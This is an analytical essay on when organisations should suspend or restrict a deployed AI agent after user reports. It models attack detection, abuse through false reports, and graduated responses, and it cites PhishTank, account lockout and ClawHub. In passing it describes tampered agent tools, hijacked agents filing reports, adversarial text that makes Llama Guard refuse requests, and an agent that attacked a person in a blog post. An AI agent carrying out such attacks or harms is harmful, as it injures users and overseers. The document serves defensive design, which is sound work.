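When a fault affects many people, waiting for the first report can take longer than reviewing it. In the worked example, which has 10,000 sessions a day, a tampered tool that compromises 5% of them affects about 21 users an hour. Each user has a 1.72% chance of reporting it, so the tool compromises 58 sessions on average, over nearly three hours, before the first genuine report arrives. Locking the agent immediately, instead of after a half-hour review, would prevent about 10 more compromised sessions. An immediate lock would prevent more harm at night, when a report might go unread for 12 hours while the tool compromises another 250 sessions.

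A rule that requires many reports gains even less from being automatic. Users send about 18 reports on such a day, so 20 reports take more than a day to arrive, and by then the tool has compromised over 500 sessions. Even an attack on every session would affect about 1,160 users before 20 of them reported it, and a half-hour check would add about 210. An organisation that requires many reports before it acts can therefore usually accept the delay of having somebody read them, as long as somebody is on duty.

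Asking users to confirm each other's reports is slower still. In *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, Moore and Clayton compared four weeks of listings from 2007 on PhishTank, a public website where volunteers submit suspected phishing pages and vote on them, with a commercial company's list. For ordinary phishing sites on both lists, PhishTank received submissions about 11 minutes earlier on average than the company, but its voters confirmed them about 16 hours later than the company's staff did.

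### How false reports shut down a healthy agent

Suppose the organisation in the worked deployment locks its agent for the rest of the day after three reports. Users of a clean agent send about ten mistaken reports a day, so the third arrives after about seven hours on average. Even with no attacker, the agent would avoid a lockdown on only about one day a year.

A rule of 20 reports is much safer against accidental lockdowns, which chance alone would trigger on only about 1.3 days a year. An attacker could still exploit it, because the ten mistaken reports expected on an average day already count toward the 20. Adding ten false reports on a clean day would trigger the lockdown 54% of the time, adding 15 would trigger it 97% of the time, and adding 20 would always be enough. Ten false reports count as much as the genuine reports from about 580 compromised sessions, because so few affected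 users notice and report an attack.

An attacker could persuade 10 or 20 people to complain together, or create that many accounts alone (a Sybil attack). Someone who had hijacked other people's browser agents might also make those agents press the report button from real accounts, unless the agents can't access it.

An attacker can also plant material that makes a healthy agent look suspect, so that honest users report it. The genuine password notice at the bank that Doing and colleagues studied had this effect by accident. Measures against fake accounts don't stop these reports, because they come from real people describing something they saw.

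Attackers can provoke false alarms in software too. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied the safety filters that block harmful requests to language models. They assumed an attacker could slip a short piece of text into a prompt template, the fixed wording that a program adds to each user's request. An attacker who also knew the filter's internal workings could use about 30 innocuous-looking characters to make Meta's Llama Guard 3 reject over 97% of users' requests. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists this method among three prominent ways to deny service to users of language models.

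An attacker who can edit the template has already broken into something or tricked somebody, and could have shut the program down directly. Using the filter instead helps the attacker because the failure looks like a safety measure working as intended. A lockdown triggered by reports would disguise an attack in the same way.

### When a lockdown costs more than the attack

Let p be the probability that an agent really is compromised, D the damage that a lockdown would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the lockdown, which users bear either way. Locking the agent down is worthwhile when

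p × D > C.

A shopping assistant with the worked deployment's 10,000 sessions a day handles about 417 an hour. If each session is worth $1 to the shop and its customers (all costs here are invented), an hour's lockdown costs about $417. If a tampered tool overcharges 5% of customers by $10, the attack costs about $208 an hour, so suspending the whole assistant would do more harm than the attack, even if the shop were certain the attack was real. If the tool instead steals card details from the same 5%, at a cost of $500 per victim, the damage is about $10,400 an hour, and a lockdown makes sense once p is above 4%.

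Whether 20 reports in a day bring p above 4% depends on how common attacks and false alarms are. Suppose that one day in 1,000 is a bad day, with 5% of sessions compromised. Locking down at 20 reports catches 36% of bad days and happens by chance on 0.35% of clean ones, so about 9% of lockdowns would be genuine. That is enough to justify a lockdown for stolen cards. But if somebody also sends 20 false reports once a month, only about 1% of lockdowns would be genuine. Besides causing some downtime, the attacker would have made the alarm useless, because the shop would do better to ignore it.

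A false lockdown of a hospital agent can injure people. Suppose the agent passes on test results and prepares medication orders, also in 417 sessions an hour, and that one in 2,000 interrupted sessions and one in 100 compromised sessions lead to serious harm to a patient. An hour of lockdown and an hour of an attack on 5% of sessions would then each cause about 0.2 cases of serious harm. Suspending the agent would not reduce the expected harm, even if staff knew that an outsider had hijacked it. The hospital needs a response that stops the altered orders but lets the test results through.

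### Earlier systems with the same weakness

Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop people guessing. Anyone who knows the username can then lock out the owner by entering wrong passwords on purpose. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses includes this problem as *Overly Restrictive Account Lockout Mechanism* (CWE-645), a lockout so easy to trigger that attackers can use it to deny service.

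*Overly Restrictive Account Lockout Mechanism*, an entry copied in GCVE's public vulnerability database, suggests several remedies. One is to consider the network address that attempts come from as well as the username, which helps separate the attacker's attempts from the owner's. Another is to make lockouts longer as wrong attempts accumulate. That would slow down somebody guessing passwords, but it would help somebody trying to keep the owner out.

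#### Reports that affect only the reporter

Microsoft Entra, a service that manages logins for organisations, can ask employees to confirm a login on their phones. If an employee reports an unexpected request, Microsoft classes that employee's own account as high-risk. The organisation decides whether to block high-risk accounts or just require a new password. Microsoft's earlier fraud alert, which it removed in March 2025, had a setting that automatically blocked anyone who reported fraud.

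This design is hard to abuse because a report affects only the person who sends it. To lock out a colleague with a false report, an attacker would need the colleague's phone. Someone who knew the colleague's password could trigger a request and wait for the colleague to report it, but then the password has leaked and the colleague should change it.

Security companies treat the same user report differently. Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious MFA request reported by user in Entra ID* rates its severity as only "Informational". Elastic's *Entra ID User Reported Suspicious Activity* lists innocent explanations, such as a shared account, travel or unfamiliarity with the requests, and advises analysts to contact the employee before resetting a password. Checking first is reasonable because anyone might send such a report by mistake, but it slows the response somewhat.

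#### Four accounts to hide an add-on

Social networks have a cruder version of the problem. Groups of users agree to report an account they dislike, hoping the moderation system will suspend it.

ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons to an AI agent called OpenClaw, once had a reporting rule that was easy to abuse. In early 2026, after malicious add-ons, known as skills, had appeared there, it began to let any signed-in user report a skill. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, ClawHub automatically hid any skill reported by more than three users, and each user could have up to 20 active reports. Four accounts could therefore hide any skill, and could keep up to 20 hidden at once.

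At the time, ClawHub required publishers to have a GitHub account at least a week old, but reporters only had to sign in. Moderators could restore a hidden skill and ban people who abused the report feature. This limited how long the damage lasted, but the skill stayed hidden until a moderator looked at it.

ClawHub soon came to rely more on software. Two scanners did most of its screening between February and May 2026, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. The marketplace's policy page, OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, gives no number of reports at which a skill is hidden. The policy keeps weaker signals out of automatic enforcement, and publishers close to an automatic ban can get a warning and a deadline first. A staff command reproduced by Tessl marks a report as confirmed and hides the skill in one step, which suggests that a person decides whether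 to hide it.

Lockdowns triggered by automatic scanners can also be too drastic. Under ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, if the scanner flagged one uploaded skill as malicious, ClawHub hid everything by the same publisher until an administrator lifted the hold. Anyone who could get a publisher to include something the scanner would flag could have taken down all of that publisher's skills without filing a false report.

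#### Rigging a vote

PhishTank required several users to vote before it declared a site to be phishing, but it still listed some innocent sites. Moore and Clayton found 39 sites that voters had wrongly classed as phishing before PhishTank reversed the decision. Thirty of them belonged to real banks, and voters once classed eBay's main address as phishing. The vote had been unanimous in 12 of the 42 decisions that PhishTank reversed. These look like honest mistakes, often about a company that used an unfamiliar address. An attacker who wanted to discredit such a site would have needed fewer false votes, because some honest users would already have voted against it.

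Moore and Clayton then considered simple rules for keeping dishonest voters out, and showed how each could be evaded. Hardly any reports about agents are genuine, which is an important difference from PhishTank's. The last column applies the same rules to the worked deployment.

| Rule | Why it fails at PhishTank | How it would work for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how much each user can do | Some honest users vote thousands of times, and attackers can register many accounts | Honest users would lose little, because few report often, but fake accounts would still get through |
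| Count only users who have often been right | 97% of submissions are phishing, so an attacker can earn a good record by always voting yes | Hardly anyone could earn a good record, because only one report in 580 is genuine |
| Ignore users who are often wrong | Ignoring everyone with more than 5% invalid submissions would exclude 44% of submitters | It would exclude almost everyone who reports |

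Staged faults would let people build a track record faster, but only if the faults are hard to recognise as staged. Moore and Clayton warn that an attacker can automate any decision that is easy to guess. If every staged fault looks alike, an attacker can report them correctly for months and then use the resulting reputation against a healthy agent.

Their best suggestion for PhishTank was to count only its trusted moderators' votes whenever it suspected an attack. The 25 moderators already cast 74% of the votes, so the site could have kept running. A company could similarly choose a few trained employees whose reports still count during a flood of false ones. However, an attacker could send obviously false reports just before a real attack to make the company ignore everyone else. The other reports should therefore stay in the queue for somebody to read, even while they have no automatic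 effect.

### Steps short of suspension

An organisation can respond to a report without suspending the agent for everyone. The table lists possible responses and how much evidence seems reasonable for each.

| Response | When to use it | Harm if the agent is healthy | What abuse would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the reporter's own session | Within seconds, on one report | One person's task waits | Access to that person's account |
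| Require approval for risky actions | Within seconds, on several reports | Everyone has to answer more prompts | Several accounts, for little gain |
| Remove risky permissions, such as sending, paying or deleting | Within minutes, once the logs support the reports | Tasks that need those permissions stop | False reports and misleading evidence |
| Suspend the agent for everyone | After a person has confirmed the fault | All work with the agent stops | Deceiving a trained reviewer |

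A pause can start immediately because a mistaken one does little harm. In the example deployment, only one report in 580 is genuine, so pausing on every report is worthwhile if a compromised session would do at least about 580 times as much harm as a pause. If a pause costs the user $5 worth of time, a compromised session would have to cost at least about $2,900. A loss that large is plausible for an agent that can pay invoices, but not for one that recommends books.

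A badly timed pause can itself do damage, for instance by stopping an agent after it has paid for a flight but before it has saved the booking. The software should therefore let the current action finish, unless that action is the problem, and tell the user what the agent has and hasn't done. A pause also protects only the user who reports. If a tampered tool affects 500 people in a day and nine of them report it, the other 491 people's agents keep running.

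Requiring approval is quick and easy to reverse, but it depends on people reading the prompts, and Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through. People might pay more attention to the prompts if an organisation turned them on for an afternoon and explained why, rather than leaving them on permanently, though Anthropic's experiment didn't test this.

Removing a permission doesn't require anyone to pay attention. A mail agent that can't send anything can't leak data by email, but it can still search the inbox and write drafts. Removing the hospital agent's ability to place medication orders would stop the altered orders, and staff would still receive test results. But removing permissions doesn't help with a hiring agent that ranks a planted candidate first, because the harm is in the ranking itself.

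The organisation can also switch off one tool and leave the others running. In the worked deployment, each of the 20 tools has its own alarm, which goes off at five reports a day. An attacker could disable a tool with five false reports, fewer than it takes to set off the alarm for the whole agent. But disabling one tool would stop only 500 of the day's 10,000 sessions, and disabling all 20 would take up to 100 reports.

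### Making accusers pay

Researchers have studied false accusations in networks of small devices, such as battlefield sensors, that have no central administrator. In most early proposals, the devices voted on whether to expel an accused device by revoking its credentials. Clulow and Moore, in *Suicide for the Common Good*, point out that attackers can vote against honest devices without penalty, invent extra identities, or misbehave in front of fewer devices than the vote requires. An attacker who hijacks an agent for only a few users would likewise stay below the number of reports needed to trigger a lockdown.

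Clulow and Moore proposed letting a single device expel another, but only by giving up its own membership. The accuser broadcasts a signed message naming itself and the accused, and the other devices then ignore both. This is much faster than a vote, and it limits abuse because ten malicious devices can remove at most ten honest ones. *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) notes that when devices vote instead, attackers with enough devices in one area to win can expel every honest device there.

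Sacrificing the accuser to remove the accused is a fair exchange only if the two are worth about the same. Clulow and Moore say that a tiny sensor must not be able to remove a base station, and Moore and colleagues warn that attackers could sacrifice cheap devices to remove valuable ones. A user account and an agent are even less equal in value. An attacker would give up a free account to stop an agent that serves 10,000 people a day.

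Penalties for mistaken reports would fall mostly on honest users. If each mistaken report in the worked deployment led to its sender losing one day's access to the agent, users would lose about 580 days of access for every compromised session they exposed. Many would stop reporting anything they weren't sure of, and users are seldom sure. HAT-Lab participants who sensed a problem often couldn't say what it was.

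#### Leaving it to somebody else

Even people who are certain that an agent is misbehaving may prefer to let somebody else report it. *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks* (Raya, Manshaei and colleagues, 2008) analysed this choice for cars that warn each other about road conditions. Expelling a car that sends false warnings benefits every driver nearby, but only the cars that act bear the burden. If the harm from the false warnings stays constant, each car's best choice is to wait and leave the expulsion to the last cars able to do it. In simulated city traffic, those last cars had usually driven out of range, and the network expelled no cars.

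The cars did better by acting sooner when the harm grew with every delay. Users whose files are disappearing are in the same position and will probably report the agent despite a penalty. But a user who merely finds an agent's hotel recommendation odd loses little by waiting, and so has good reason to leave the reporting to the next customer.

#### A smaller penalty

Chen, Patankar and colleagues, in *Zigzag*, tried to soften the sacrifice. Each device has a trust score between 0 and 1, and an accusation costs both sides the same amount of trust:

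loss = β × accuser's trust × accused's trust

Here β is a number from 0 to 1 that the accuser can set according to how serious the misbehaviour seems. If β is 0.5, an accuser with a score of 0.8 and an accused device with a score of 0.9 each lose 0.36. An authority later reviews the case. If it upholds the accusation, the accuser gets the 0.36 back plus a bonus. If it rejects the accusation, only the accused device gets its trust back.

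The bonus is a fraction γ of the loss. Chen and colleagues keep γ below 1, because otherwise two malicious devices could build up trust by accusing each other. But this also means that an accuser has to be fairly sure. If the authority always judges correctly and the accuser is right with probability p, the accuser's expected gain is

p × γ × loss − (1 − p) × loss,

which is positive only if p is greater than 1/(1 + γ). With γ below 1, that is always more than 50%. A device with a good detector may often be that confident. An organisation needs to hear from people who are much less certain, so even this milder scheme would discourage most of the reports it wants.

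Penalties make more sense for deliberately false reports than for honest mistakes. ClawHub threatens to act against accounts that abuse reporting, but bad faith is hard to prove and a banned attacker can open another account. Pausing the reporter's own session is a better deterrent, because the inconvenience is small and a false report affects only the person who sent it. The pause could still discourage someone with a deadline from reporting, so users should be able to send a report without pausing their work.

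### Evidence that reporters can't supply

Before an organisation restricts an agent for everyone, it should have some evidence that didn't come from the reporters, such as a log showing that the agent sent data to an unfamiliar address or that a tool's description changed overnight. Suppose an automatic check finds such evidence on 80% of bad days and 1% of clean ones (invented figures), and the organisation acts only when the check finds evidence and the rule of 20 is also met. False lockdowns would then happen by chance about once in 78 years, and an attacker who sent 20 false reports would succeed 1% of the time. But the organisation would catch 29% of bad days, instead of 36% with the rule alone.

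These figures assume that whatever misleads the users doesn't also mislead the check. Planted content could easily mislead both, since a page full of suspicious instructions might trigger a scanner as well as alarm a person. The check should therefore examine the agent's actions rather than the content it read, especially since models didn't follow most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues tested.

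#### Who can trigger a lockdown

A report should count towards a lockdown only if it comes from an identified user and refers to a session in the organisation's own logs. In a company, an attacker would then need ten or more dishonest colleagues or stolen passwords. A public shopping site knows less about its customers, but it could count only reports from accounts with a past purchase, and at most one report per account per day. The daily limit would inconvenience few honest people, since hardly any of the employees Lain and colleagues studied reported often.

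These limits should apply only to the automatic count, because outsiders may have something important to report. Scott Shambaugh, for example, had never used the agent that attacked him in a blog post. A report from someone like him should go to a person, even if it can't trigger anything by itself.

#### Expiry and appeal

A lockdown should end by itself unless somebody renews it. Raya and colleagues similarly treat an expulsion by nearby devices as temporary, so that errors and abuse don't permanently remove honest members. Suppose each lockdown lasts an hour, the report count then resets, and each account can add only one report a day. An attacker who supplied every report would need a different 20 accounts for each hour of downtime, or 480 to keep the agent offline all day. If the lockdown lasted until somebody reviewed it, 20 accounts might be enough to keep the agent offline for a whole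 weekend.

Letting a lockdown expire also helps a real attacker, because a tampered tool would start working again after an hour. Somebody has to examine the evidence within that hour, or the organisation has to keep the risky permissions switched off when it restores the rest. Moore and colleagues suggested the opposite default for devices in a network, which would be removed unless their neighbours approved them again at regular intervals. That could suit an agent's most dangerous permissions, such as making large payments, but only if the people responsible for the agent give the approval. If users gave it, an attacker could block those permissions by getting users to withhold approval.

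People who depend on a locked agent also need a way to object. ClawHub lets the owner of a hidden skill see what caused the problem, and its administrators can lift a mistaken hold. A company could give its employees the same information and the name of someone authorized to restore the agent. An appeal should move the case up the queue rather than unlock the agent automatically, since an attacker can appeal too.

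### Something to fall back on

An attacker gains less from a false lockdown when the service has a good fallback. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model in 2025 without shutting down ChatGPT because it still had the previous version. A shop can send customers to its ordinary search page if its AI agent is locked down. Neither fallback helps if the fault is in something it shares with the system it replaces, such as a database of prices.

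A hospital would probably have to use staff in place of the agent. Handling all 417 sessions an hour by telephone, at 5 minutes each, would require about 35 people on duty at once, which is unrealistic for a service the hospital hopes never to use. If only one session in 20 is urgent, two people could handle the urgent ones. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance which tasks can't wait, and practise doing them without the agent.

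The fallback needs protection too, because an attacker may trigger a lockdown to push people onto it. In *Revocation of User Certificates in a Military Ad Hoc Network*, Jormakka and Jormakka let devices keep communicating at a lower security level when they can't get the latest list of revoked certificates. That may be a sensible trade-off for soldiers who might otherwise lose contact. But if a hospital's fallback is a telephone line that accepts medication orders without checking who is calling, an attacker can get the agent suspended and phone in false orders without having to hijack the agent.
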